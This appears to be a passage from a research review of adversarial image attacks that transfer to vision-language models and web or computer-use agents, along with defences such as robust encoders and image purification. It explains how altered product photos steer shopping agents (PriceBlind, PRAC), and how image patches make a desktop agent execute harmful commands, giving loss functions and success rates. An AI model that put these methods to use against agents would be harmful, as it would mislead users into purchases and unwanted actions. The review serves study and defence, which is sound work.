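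VCP-Attack uses only the leading directions to match images and succeeded on 94 per cent of images across seven open VLMs, compared with 72 per cent for M-Attack. It also used more surrogates and up to 50 reference photographs on each side, so its higher success rate can't be attributed to the shared directions alone. The overlap figures come from unaltered images. All eight encoders are also large members of one broad family, so the figures don't show whether a small encoder shares its leading directions with a large one.

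Still, the finding fits the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues describe. An attacker who wants a model to output "bus" needs the two encoders to represent buses in similar ways, even if they differ in how they distinguish one bus from another. This may be part of the reason the descriptions elicited by M-Attack usually contained some of the target's keywords but seldom all of them.

PRAF-Attack's results suggest that the choice of layer also matters. Wang, Ma and colleagues removed intermediate-layer matching from their attack but still matched the final embeddings. The table gives success rates in per cent on 100 image pairs.

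| Victim model | Full attack | Without intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 94 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 92 | 77 |
| Claude 4.6 | 76 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 36 |

If encoders converged on a common final embedding, matching that embedding should have been enough. It nearly was for LLaVA, a family of models built on CLIP, but success on GPT-5.4 fell by almost half. The surrogates' final layers may be the most specialised, while earlier layers contain more that other models share. This agrees with Herbst and colleagues' observation about final layers. But matching several layers also constrains the image more tightly, which has improved transfer in other attacks whether or not the encoders had much in common. Measuring neighbour overlap layer by layer between the surrogates and Qwen2.5-VL, which anyone can download, would help decide between these explanations.

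The preliminary encoder test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* suggests that vision encoders are partly similar. The success rate of its attack, PriceBlind, fell from 82 per cent on CLIP ViT-L/14 to between 39 and 52 per cent on the three other encoders, a drop of more than a third on each. Unaltered images and random noise gave rates of 4 and 7 per cent in the paper's main test, so even 39 per cent is probably real transfer. Still, the paper lists the attack's dependence on CLIP as a limitation.

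### Rival explanations

At least three things other than convergence could explain the transfer. The surrogate and the victim may have learned from many of the same pictures, since most developers draw on the public internet. The victim's encoder may be a copy of CLIP or have been trained on CLIP's outputs. The altered image may also contain a faint picture of the target, which any good vision system could recognise even if it works differently from the surrogate internally.

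These explanations overlap. Shared data is one possible cause of convergence, and a faint picture of the target would fool two encoders only because both have learned to recognise the target. But the explanations lead to different predictions in some cases.

| Explanation | Encoders trained on separate pictures | Victim with no link to CLIP | Changes with no recognisable trace of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
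| Convergence with ability | transfer if both are capable | transfer | transfer |
| Shared training data | little transfer | transfer if the data overlap | transfer |
| Descent from CLIP | little transfer unless both learned from CLIP | little transfer | transfer |
| Visible traces | transfer | transfer | little transfer |

UnivIntruder succeeded against ordinary classifiers, which suggests that descent from CLIP doesn't fully explain transfer. But attacks transfer less well between encoder families, which shows that relatedness still helps. In the work on M-Attack, the changes that transferred best also showed the clearest detail, which fits the idea that transferable changes contain visible traces of the target. However, in 2023 Zhao, Pang and colleagues fooled an open VLM with changes in which they could find no trace of the target.

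The attack results give the least direct support to the idea that encoders converge as they become more capable. If such convergence were the main cause of transfer, newer and more capable victim models should have become easier to fool, and large surrogates should have worked better than small ones. Claude did become easier to fool, but OpenAI's models became harder, and small surrogates worked about as well as much larger ones. The evidence better fits a narrower explanation, in which capable encoders agree about what ordinary pictures show, and an attack transfers to the extent that its changes resemble something an ordinary picture could contain. On this account, a small encoder is a good enough surrogate once it can recognise the target, and further size adds little.

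Researchers could test this directly by training small and large encoders on two collections of photographs with no pictures in common, without using CLIP at any stage. They would then compute altered images on each encoder and try them on all the others. If the images transferred as well between encoders trained on different collections as between those trained on the same one, shared data could not be the cause. Researchers should also measure neighbour overlap on both the original and the altered photographs, because the attack relies on the altered ones.

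Researchers could test for visible traces of the target by showing people the magnified changes without the photograph and asking what they depict. If such traces cause the transfer, then among images that match the target equally well on the surrogate, those whose changes people can identify should transfer much better. Researchers could also add the changes made for one photograph to a different one. The changes should still work if they form a faint picture of the target, such as a bus, but fail if they depend on the details of the first photograph.

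## Transferred images against web and computer-use agents

In the experiments so far, the victim model only answered questions. A web or computer-use agent is a VLM that also acts. It receives a request and a screenshot, writes an action such as a click at a certain place, and gets a new screenshot after software carries it out. A user can check the picture when a chat assistant mistakes a dog for a bus, but a shopping agent that misreads a product photo may buy the product before anybody looks.

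In an attack on an agent, the altered image comes from a third party, such as a seller, and the user wants an honest result. In the jailbreak studies, the person who supplies the image wants the model to misbehave. Buying a product is an ordinary action, so safety training gives the agent no reason to refuse.

An attacker can change what an object appears to be, or try to make the agent write an exact command. Suppose a user wants the planter that holds the most plants. If the agent sees five plants in a photo of one, it will work out for itself which button to click. This attack is close to a targeted misdescription, and matching embeddings may be enough. Forcing an exact command is more like making LLaVA repeat a fixed sentence, as Bailey and colleagues did, and normally requires optimizing the image against an end-to-end loss on a whole VLM.

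### What makes agents harder to attack

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy got commercial assistants to describe a pizza as elephants, but the altered picture filled the whole image. In a web agent's screenshot, a product photo fills only a small part, and the name and price beside it may contradict what the photo appears to show.

Websites also process the photos that sellers upload. The test shop in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) halves the photo's width and height, compresses it as a JPEG and enlarges it again before the agent sees it, which removes some of the attacker's fine changes. The attack in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) is built on several CLIP encoders and combines many crops of the photo, partly to withstand such processing.

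The attacker doesn't know the exact request, the photo's position on the page or the agent's earlier steps, which usually stay in its input. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, found that leaving these steps out when optimising their attack on shopping agents reduced its success from 99 to 81 per cent on agents that wrote out their reasoning, and from 86 to 60 per cent on agents that wrote only actions. But a seller can try many versions of a photo in private and upload the best.

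### Altered photos on shopping and forum sites

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (2024, later retitled *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*), Wu, Koh and colleagues wrote 200 tasks for VisualWebArena, a benchmark with realistic shopping, classifieds and forum sites. They altered one image in each task, with a perturbation budget of 16, and checked whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. They used only tasks that their best agent could normally complete, and started the agent on the page with the altered image.

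The attacks had two kinds of goal. In "illusioning", the attacker makes the agent get a fact about the page wrong, such as the colour of a product. In "goal misdirection", the attacker makes the agent do something other than what the user requested, such as posting a comment.

Many web agents of the time included a captioner, a small open VLM that describes every image on the page in text for the main model. Wu and colleagues used LLaVA for this. Their captioner attack raises the probability that LLaVA writes a caption of the attacker's choice, so the attacker has full access to the component under attack. Their CLIP attack needs no access to any part of the agent. It maximises

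Σᵢ [ cos( fᵢ(x′), gᵢ(t⁺) ) − cos( fᵢ(x′), gᵢ(t⁻) ) ]

over four CLIP models, where t⁺ is the false description, t⁻ is the true one, and fᵢ and gᵢ are the image and text encoders. The optimiser is SSA-CWA, the method used against Bard. The researchers also had VLMs describe intermediate versions of each image and kept the version whose description came closest to the target, so the attack doesn't rely on transfer alone.

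The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The last two columns are for illusioning.

| Model behind the agent | Captioner attack, illusioning | Captioner attack, misdirection | CLIP attack, no captions | CLIP attack, model writes its own captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75 | 57 | 21 | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56 | 28 | 12 | 32 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58 | 45 | 18 | 26 |
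| GPT-4o | 48 | 11 | 18 | 34 |

The captioner attack does far better, but it has little effect on the main model's vision. GPT-4V described the same altered images accurately 95 per cent of the time when shown them directly, and never gave the attacker's caption. The agent failed because it relied on the captioner's false caption over its own view of the image. When the main model wrote the captions itself, the attack succeeded in only 5 or 6 per cent of tasks. So these images, which were optimised through a whole VLM to produce chosen text, transferred no better than the jailbreak images of 2024.

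That 5 or 6 per cent probably consists mostly of ordinary mistakes that happened to suit the attacker, so it is a rough baseline for the CLIP attack. Rates of 12 to 21 per cent are not far above it, and with at most 200 tasks the differences between the four models may be chance. Agents without captions also make more mistakes in general. GPT-4V completed 60 per cent of the users' tasks when it had no captions and 82 per cent when it had LLaVA's.

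GPT-4V's captions matched the attacker's description for 58 per cent of the CLIP attack's images. The agent achieved the attacker's goal in 43 per cent of tasks when it captioned each image separately, and in 21 per cent when it saw only the screenshot. More than half of the successful misdescriptions therefore failed to achieve the attacker's goal once the photo was part of a page. This drop is a better guide to the difficulty of attacking agents than a comparison with M-Attack's success rates, which come from a different attack.

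Wu and colleagues used artificial screenshots to look for the cause. Each screenshot contained one altered image and three ordinary ones, and the model had to pick the image that matched the false description.

| Width of image / width of screenshot, in pixels | No other text | Text about the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
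| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

Truthful text lowered the attack's success rate in every row, and larger images succeeded more often. The researchers stress the image's size relative to the screenshot, but its absolute size seems to matter too. With text present, a 256-pixel image in the large screenshot succeeded more often than a 128-pixel image in the small one, although it filled a smaller share of the screen.

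Resizing was less of an obstacle. The images fooled GPT-4V about equally often whatever their final resolution, provided that the researchers had computed them at a low resolution of 180 pixels. The researchers suggest that optimising at a higher resolution makes overfitting more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their jailbreak images.

The choice of surrogates mattered here too. If only false descriptions of visual features count as successes, 71 per cent of the images built on all four encoders together fooled GPT-4V. With a single encoder, the rate ranged from 9 per cent for ViT-B/32 to 31 per cent for the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14. The 224-pixel version of ViT-L/14 reached 20 per cent. Direct tests of a surrogate's input resolution are rare. The higher resolution did better in this one, though an 11-point gap could be chance in a test of this size.

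When the user asked for something else on the same page, successful images worked again in 56 to 70 per cent of cases for the CLIP attack and 67 to 87 per cent for the captioner attack. The results table has no misdirection figures for the CLIP attack, which is unsurprising given the earlier failures to hide instructions in embeddings.

### Patches that must trigger an exact command

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a more difficult attack. Its malicious image patches (MIPs) make an agent that controls a Windows computer write a complete harmful command, which the agent's software then executes. One of the two commands fills the computer's memory, and the other opens a pornographic website. The patch covers about a seventh of the screen and appears either in the desktop background or in a social media post. The perturbation budget is 25, larger than in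 most of the studies described earlier.

Aichberger and colleagues attacked an agent in which a screen parser marks and lists the buttons, text and images on the screen, and a VLM from the Llama 3.2 Vision family reads that list along with the screenshot. They counted an attack as successful only if the VLM's output exactly matched the command the attacker wanted.

The commands are 33 and 52 tokens long, so even a small chance of error on each token makes the full command much less likely to appear. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, random sampling produces the whole 33-token command 72 per cent of the time. At 0.90 per token, the figure is 3 per cent. An attack that only needs the model to misdescribe an image avoids this problem, because "bus", "a red bus" and "a vehicle in traffic" can all count as success.

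The next table shows how robust the patches were to changes. The figures are success rates in per cent when the model always picks its most likely token, and the ranges cover different commands and settings.

| What was new to the patch | Patch made for one request and one screen | Patch made for 12 requests and 12 screens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| The request | 57–100 | 100 |
| The screen | 0 | 99–100 |
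| Request and screen | – | 100 |
| Request, screen and parser | – | 40–98 |
| Request and screen, after several steps | – | 42–67 |

A patch made for one screen failed when the desktop icons moved or other posts appeared below it. Training the patch on a dozen screens nearly eliminated the problem. In the multi-step test, the agent started from an empty desktop, opened a browser and found the social media site by itself, and the researchers then inserted the patch into the screenshot. Random sampling lowered most of the rates in the table. With a new request and a new screen, for example, they ranged from 75 to 90 per cent.

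Aichberger and colleagues optimised a single patch on three Llama models: the 11-billion-parameter model before and after instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned 90-billion-parameter model. The patch worked at least 90 per cent of the time on each. It never worked on the untuned 90-billion-parameter model, which they had not used in the optimisation, although it made that model slightly more likely to produce the command.

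The surrogates thus included a tuned version of the model on which the patch failed. Bailey and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues each optimised images jointly on a group of surrogates, and those images also failed on models outside the group. Safety training is unlikely to explain the patch's failure, since the model on which it failed had not been instruction-tuned. The exact wording and the use of whole VLMs as surrogates are more likely causes, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

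The researchers argue that the patches are dangerous anyway, because an attacker can post them widely and only a few agents need to be running one of the targeted models. That is plausible for agents built on popular open models. The results give no reason to expect the same patches to work on a commercial agent whose model the attacker can't download.

### Product photos that override a price limit

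PriceBlind, the attack in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, combines the two aims. The user asks for the cheapest product, and the attacker alters the photo of an expensive one, within a perturbation budget of 8, so that the agent clicks on it. One part of the loss, computed on whole VLMs, raises the probability of the attacker's target click coordinates. The other moves the photo's embedding towards the average embedding of 500 cheap household and office goods and away from its original embedding.

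The test used 200 simulated shop pages, each with one expensive and one cheap product. With full access to the model, PriceBlind succeeded on 82 per cent of pages against Mobile-Agent-v2, an agent built on Qwen-VL, and on 79 per cent against AppAgent, which uses LLaVA-1.6. Without an attack, both agents chose the expensive product 4 per cent of the time. On Mobile-Agent-v2, the coordinate loss alone reached 45 per cent and the embedding loss alone 39 per cent, roughly adding up to the 82 per cent achieved with both losses.

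The images used against the commercial models were built on Qwen-VL alone or on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 together. The table shows the percentage of the time each model picked the expensive product.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Best Deal" written on the photo | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| Pop-up | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| PriceBlind, one surrogate | 13 | 11 | 9 |
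| PriceBlind, two surrogates | 41 | 39 | 35 |

In a further test on GPT-4o, images built on LLaVA-1.6 alone succeeded 16 per cent of the time, and images built on Qwen-VL alone succeeded 13 per cent of the time. Using both models raised the rate to 41 per cent. Adding MiniGPT-4 as a third surrogate raised it to 43 per cent, and adding InternVL as a fourth raised it to 45. The paper calls these figures descriptive and rounded. With 200 pages, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the third and fourth surrogates may have contributed nothing.

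The increase in success rate from one surrogate to two is too large to be chance. Having two attempts can't explain it either, because the Qwen-VL and LLaVA images would together have covered only 29 per cent of pages even if they had succeeded on entirely different ones. The joint image must have exploited something that neither single image did.

This is unlike the jailbreak images, which did not transfer at all with eight surrogates. The difference may be partly because a click takes only a few tokens and the page offers just two products. An attack that left the model unable to decide would succeed about half the time, so rates of 35 to 41 per cent on the commercial models don't prove that the expensive product looked cheap to them. The 82 per cent rate on Mobile-Agent-v2 is harder to explain by confusion. Altering the cheap product's photo in the same way would be a useful control. If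 the models then avoided that product just as often, the attack would be causing confusion rather than a specific false belief.

The embedding loss may also explain much of the transfer. The paper doesn't give GPT-4o's results for each half of the loss, but it reports a rerun of X-Transfer, an attack that Huang and colleagues designed for CLIP encoders. X-Transfer reached 36 per cent on GPT-4o and 32 per cent on Gemini, only 5 and 7 points below PriceBlind. So whole VLMs were at best slightly better surrogates than CLIP encoders on this task, although the two attacks differ in other ways.

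The conditions favoured the attacker. The optimisation used the screenshot and the product's position, which a real seller would seldom know. The commercial models received one screenshot and gave one set of coordinates, with no earlier steps and no chance to open the product page or correct a mistake. The paper warns against treating these rates as estimates for complete agents.

The attack's success rate fell from 82 to 52 per cent when the agent received the page's underlying text along with the screenshot. With the text alone it was 13 per cent. An agent that receives no image can't be affected by altered pixels, so some of the measured success in that test must have another cause. Success also depended on how the user worded the request. It was about 68 per cent when the user set a strict limit of 50 dollars and about 95 per cent when they asked for the best deal.

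In successful attacks, the agents often acknowledged the price and explained it away. The largest of the paper's three groups, at 45 per cent of the reasoning inspected, consisted of remarks such as the claim that a 499-dollar item looked like better value. The paper notes that these explanations may be rationalisations, but they suggest that reading the price correctly was not always enough to protect the user.

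### Tests on newer agents

Seip and Hein removed some of the advantages that PriceBlind's attacker had. Their product photo appeared among five, at a position the attacker couldn't predict and beside competitors they couldn't choose, and the agent reached the page through its normal sequence of steps. Because the right coordinates changed with the position, they did not optimise for a particular click. Their attack, PRAC, works on attention, the weights that decide how much each earlier token contributes when a transformer writes the next one. For an output token t it maximises

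log [ A(t, P) / A(t, V) ],

where A(t, P) is the total attention weight on the attacker's photo and A(t, V) is the weight on the whole screenshot. The photo doesn't have to look like anything else. It only has to crowd out its rivals.

When the attacker had full access to the models and a budget of 8, four open models chose the attacker's product 84 per cent of the time on average, compared with 21 per cent when the photo was unaltered. On an accommodation site with eight listings, the figures were 51 and 11 per cent. In the shop, an attack using a standard end-to-end loss on the agent's written reasoning succeeded 61 per cent of the time.

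The images also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models. On three of the four versions tested, the success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the rate on the original model. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, it dropped from 94 to 58 per cent, or from 81 to 35 per cent when the agent wrote only actions. The images transferred between related models much better than the malicious patches did, perhaps because PRAC doesn't depend on exact wording.

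Seip and Hein optimised one image on three open models together and tried it on two unrelated commercial models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both chose the product about as often as they would have without the attack. PriceBlind had gained more than 30 points on older commercial models with only two surrogates. The difference may come from the models attacked, but PriceBlind also had an easier task, with two products, a known layout and a single step.

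Seip and Hein also tested the CLIP attack of Wu and colleagues and found no effect, with agents choosing the product 20 per cent of the time. They conclude that CLIP embeddings don't transfer to these VLMs, but their experiment doesn't establish that. They measured which product the agent chose, not how it would describe the photo, and attacks on CLIP encoders have made other Qwen and GLM models misdescribe pictures. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the user often asked for a visible property that the attacker could fake. A request for just a T-shirt gives the attacker less to fake. Seip and Hein also gave the attack half the budget that Wu and colleagues did.

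*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests swapping one product for another, which suits embedding attacks better. In its test of browser agents, a seller alters a photo of a watch made of candy to match the embedding of an Apple Watch. An agent that misidentifies the watch may treat the listing as a bargain. The paper also tests product advice from six models, including ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, and concludes that sellers can use such images to promote inferior goods or sabotage a competitor's.

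None of these experiments tests a faintly altered photo on an agent built on GPT-6 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 as it carries out a complete task. M-Attack-V2 can make both models misdescribe a whole picture, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that many of these errors would disappear if the picture were shrunk to a thumbnail and shown with a truthful caption.

Visible attacks transfer between agents much more easily than hidden ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) optimised entire web pages, with visible pop-ups, against agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B, then tested a selection of those pages on agents built on Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, two models from other developers. The pages compromised those agents in 84 to 95 per cent of cases, almost as often as they compromised the original agents. A pop-up works through words and buttons that every capable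 model has learned to read, so the attack doesn't depend on the models sharing a hidden weakness.

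## Robust encoders and image cleaning as defences

A developer can train the vision encoder so that small pixel changes have little effect on its output, or clean every image before it reaches an unmodified encoder. Tests of both defences also help explain transfer, because they show which changes still affect a victim model.

### Training an encoder to resist small changes

Adversarial training shows a network altered images while it learns. FARE, a method for CLIP, starts with a copy f of the ordinary image encoder f₀ and adjusts the copy to minimise the average, over many photographs x, of

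max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², taken over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

For each photograph, a short attack searches for the change δ that pushes the embedding from a copy of CLIP furthest from the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered photograph. Training then adjusts the copy to shrink that distance. Because the copy's embeddings of ordinary pictures stay close to CLIP's, a developer can put the copy into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

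A stable encoder should be especially good at stopping targeted misdescription. If embeddings have length 1, altering the image changes its similarity to a target t by (f(x′) − f(x))·t, which can't exceed ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, so an embedding that hardly moves can't become much more similar to any target. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compared the vectors for attacked and unaltered images after the projector. Their average cosine similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with a robust encoder. For vectors of length 1, these figures correspond to distances of 0.97 and 0.32, so the limit on the change in similarity was about a third as large with the robust encoder. Training doesn't guarantee this stability, though, because the short attack used in training may miss the worst change.

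The same study built versions of LLaVA around different encoders. FARE and the similar Sim-CLIP start from ordinary CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture but was trained from scratch on web-scale data of altered images and their captions. AdvXL-G is much larger and had further adversarial training on ImageNet, while ViT-B/16 (AT) was trained on ImageNet alone. In the table, the attacker has full access to the model and a budget of 8, and aims only to make the answer wrong. Caption scores (CIDEr) measure overlap with captions written by people, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

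| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked | Reading text, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 100 | 1 | 55 | 0 | 43 |
| FARE | 88 | 13 | 49 | 14 | 31 |
| Sim-CLIP | 86 | 11 | 46 | 13 | 25 |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | 54 | 7 | 37 | 10 | 10 |
| AdvXL-G | 86 | 34 | 46 | 22 | 23 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96 | 42 | 52 | 26 | 39 |

Robust encoders lose the most performance on reading text in images. With FARE in place of CLIP, the caption score falls by about an eighth, but accuracy on text in pictures falls by more than a quarter. An encoder trained to ignore fine changes may also lose some of the detail it needs to read small letters. LLaVA was also worse at telling whether an object was in a picture, scoring 77 with FARE and 86 with CLIP.

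AdvXLCLIP-L loses much less performance on unaltered images, and a larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, loses almost none. AdvXLCLIP-H matched CLIP's caption score on these images, scored 42 per cent on reading, and still had a caption score of 44 under attack. The paper attributes FARE's weaker results to the requirement that its embeddings stay close to CLIP's, but AdvXLCLIP also had far more adversarial training, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. The paper also credits learning from images and text together, because ViT-B/16 (AT) did so badly, although that encoder is smaller and was trained on much less data.

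Even the best of these models loses more than half its caption score when the attacker has full access. Training the projector and language model on altered images too helped a little. With AdvXLCLIP-L, accuracy on attacked questions rose from 26 to 30 per cent, while the caption score on unaltered images fell from 96 to 92. Each training step included an attack that took three gradient computations, so this stage needed roughly four times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

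With ordinary CLIP, the same procedure lowered the score on unaltered captions from 100 to 55, and the strong attack still reduced it to zero. A language model apparently can't learn to compensate for an encoder whose output an attacker can change almost at will.

Adding a robust encoder alongside an ordinary one does not help either, because the attacker needs only one weak encoder. In a test with a simpler attack at the same budget, the average score across two captioning tasks and one reading task was 43 with AdvXL-G alone, 7 with CLIP alone and 8 with both.

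### Transfer between ordinary and robust encoders

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* also tested transferred images. It computed them with SSA-CWA, the method used against Bard, on a group of surrogates that included three CLIP encoders, SigLIP and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. The attack took 50 steps with a budget of 16, and GPT-4 judged whether the models' descriptions of 100 altered images named the main object. Models built on the two AdvXLCLIP encoders were 10 to 12 per cent more accurate than the next best robust models.

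That is encouraging, because the budget was four times the one used to train most of the robust encoders. But the attack was untargeted, and its surrogates were ordinary encoders. An attacker who expected a robust victim might choose a robust surrogate, and another experiment in the paper suggests that this choice matters a lot. In that experiment, untargeted attacks were transferred between four versions of LLaVA with different encoders. The table gives caption scores at a budget of 8. The scores without an attack come from a separate test in the paper that used the same training procedure.

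| Image computed on | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126 | 118 | 108 | 110 |
| CLIP | 2 | 114 | 108 | 110 |
| FARE | 45 | 19 | 105 | 105 |
| AdvXL-H | 112 | 97 | 44 | 95 |
| AdvXL-G | 114 | 100 | 93 | 47 |

Images computed on ordinary CLIP ruin CLIP's own captions but barely affect the other three models. Images computed on FARE cut CLIP's score by almost two thirds. Between these two related models, attacks therefore transfer well only from FARE to CLIP. This is probably because CLIP responds to many changes that FARE has learned to ignore, so most of the changes an attack finds on CLIP don't work on FARE. An attack on FARE has to use changes that affect even a robust encoder, and these usually affect CLIP too.

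FARE's training also keeps its embeddings of ordinary images close to CLIP's, yet adversarial images built on CLIP don't work on it. This is clearer evidence than the comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 that an attack won't necessarily transfer between encoders that handle ordinary images similarly.

The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that transfer depends on the encoder's family. Images from AdvXL-H lowered FARE's caption score by 21 points, but lowered the score of AdvXL-G, a close relative of AdvXL-H, by only 15. On questions about pictures, AdvXL-G was affected slightly more than FARE. Images from the AdvXL encoders harmed every other model's performance at least a little, whereas CLIP's images left at least one model unharmed.

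None of this shows how well M-Attack would work against a robust encoder. In the paper's targeted tests, where the attacker had full access, attacks on ordinary CLIP succeeded almost every time. FARE resisted partly at a budget of 4 and mostly failed at 8, while the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L held up at both. Running M-Attack against an AdvXLCLIP model, first with ordinary surrogates and then with robust ones, would test this.

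### Compressing and reconstructing the image

Cleaning images takes less work for a developer because it needs no new encoder. It works better the more an attack depends on detail that the cleaning removes. Blurring, for example, averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine patterns but leaves broad shapes.

JPEG compression does something similar, but more selectively. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is generally larger for finer patterns. With the standard brightness table at quality 75, making a whole block one level brighter changes the strength of the coarsest pattern by a full step, so the change survives. In a smooth block, a change made only of the finest pattern disappears if its peak is below about 6 levels.

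DiffPure goes further. It adds random noise z to the image x,

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then removes the noise and fills in plausible detail. On the usual schedule of 1,000 steps, t = 25 adds noise with a typical size of about 12 colour levels, and t = 75 adds about 31, nearly twice the largest change the attacker may make. More noise hides more of the attack, but the model also has to invent more of the real picture.

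Zhao, Li and colleagues cleaned the images from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 before giving them to three commercial models. These are the success rates in per cent.

| Cleaning | Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | M-Attack | 91 | 34 | 76 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | M-Attack-V2 | 97 | 68 | 82 |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | M-Attack | 43 | 10 | 32 |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | M-Attack-V2 | 72 | 20 | 56 |

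Without cleaning, M-Attack had reached 95 per cent on GPT-4o and 37 per cent on Claude 3.7 in Li and colleagues' tests, so compression at this quality made almost no difference. DiffPure weakened the attack much more. The share of GPT-4o's descriptions that matched at least a quarter of the target's keywords was 76 per cent after JPEG, 42 per cent after DiffPure at t = 25 and 10 per cent at t = 75. Older attacks that hardly work on GPT-4o scored between 5 and 8 per cent at t = 75, so little of M-Attack's effect remained.

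Wang, Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models with 1,000 pairs of images and the stricter threshold of 0.5. They don't state how strong the compression or the purification was. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No cleaning | JPEG | DiffPure | Share of successes left after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 61 | 41 | 14 | 23 |
| FOA-Attack | 64 | 45 | 17 | 26 |
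| M-Attack-V2 | 78 | 58 | 35 | 44 |
| MPCAttack | 82 | 68 | 38 | 46 |
| PRAF-Attack | 89 | 70 | 43 | 48 |

JPEG compression reduced the attack's success more here than on the commercial models. The compression may have been stronger, but the success threshold could also explain the difference, since a reply that changes from "a red bus" to "a vehicle" may still pass at 0.3 and fail at 0.5.

### What survives the cleaning

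If an adversarial image still works after strong purification, its effect must come from fairly coarse structure, whereas an image that stops working must have relied at least partly on fine detail. By this measure, M-Attack depends heavily on fine detail, even though its changes looked more recognisable than those of earlier attacks. The newer attacks depend less on fine detail.

Wang, Ma and colleagues attribute PRAF-Attack's durability to its design, which matches a coarse copy of the target first and also uses the encoders' intermediate layers. Their own figures cast some doubt on this, because MPCAttack does neither, yet it kept almost the same share of its successes after DiffPure and a larger share after JPEG (83 per cent, against 79 for PRAF-Attack). Both attacks use the same surrogates, including DINOv2 and a small VLM, which may partly explain the similar results. M-Attack-V2 held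 up nearly as well with CLIP encoders alone, perhaps because it averages over ten crops.

A strong attack can also lose much of its effect and still count as a success, because a description that scores 0.9 for similarity can fall a long way before it drops below the 0.5 threshold. Average similarity scores avoid that problem and show a similar pattern. M-Attack kept 34 per cent of its average score after DiffPure, while PRAF-Attack and MPCAttack both kept 56 per cent.

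An attack's success after purification also depends on the victim model. PRAF-Attack still succeeded on 53 per cent of purified images with LLaVA-1.6, which has a CLIP encoder, and on 37 per cent with Qwen2.5-VL, although the rates without purification were within three percentage points of each other. The structure that survives purification apparently works better on a model related to the surrogates, so it isn't simply a faint picture that any capable model would recognise. Showing people the difference between the purified adversarial image and a purified copy of the original would help to establish how much of that structure they can recognise.

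The results on purified images resemble those on newer OpenAI models. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 score about the same on GPT-4o without purification, but purifying the images opens a gap between them. A similar gap appears on GPT-6 Astra even when the researchers don't purify the images. This would be consistent with OpenAI using a similar defence, but any change that makes attacks harder could separate a weaker method from a stronger one.

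### Attackers who expect the defence

Both cleaning tests favour the defender because the researchers cleaned finished images and did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. JPEG compression is a known procedure, so an attacker could include an approximation of it in the optimisation, much as Hu and colleagues included the resizing rules they had inferred for GPT-4o and Claude.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* did test an informed attacker, using a simpler kind of cleaning that adds random noise to each picture before the encoder receives it. The attacker had the whole model and knew the range of the noise, though not the particular noise the user would add. To prepare for it, the attack increased the average loss over many noisy copies,

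E[ L(x′ + η) ],

where η is the random noise. Even so, the noise raised LLaVA's scores with ordinary CLIP from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders, and performance on unaltered pictures hardly suffered.

The measurements inside the model suggest why. Noise moved the vectors of attacked images much further than those of ordinary images, and back towards those of the unaltered pictures, raising the average similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The attacked images evidently lay in a narrow region that random changes easily push them out of. Images made with CWA or M-Attack may be harder to disturb, because both methods tend to avoid such regions. The noise test used images computed directly on the victim model, so it may overstate the protection against images transferred from other models.

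The paper also cautions that noise doesn't help against an attacker who can adapt fully to the defence, and presents it as a practical measure when the user's exact processing stays secret. Warning the model in the prompt that the picture might be altered helped much less, and with ordinary CLIP it brought only marginal gains against the strong attack.
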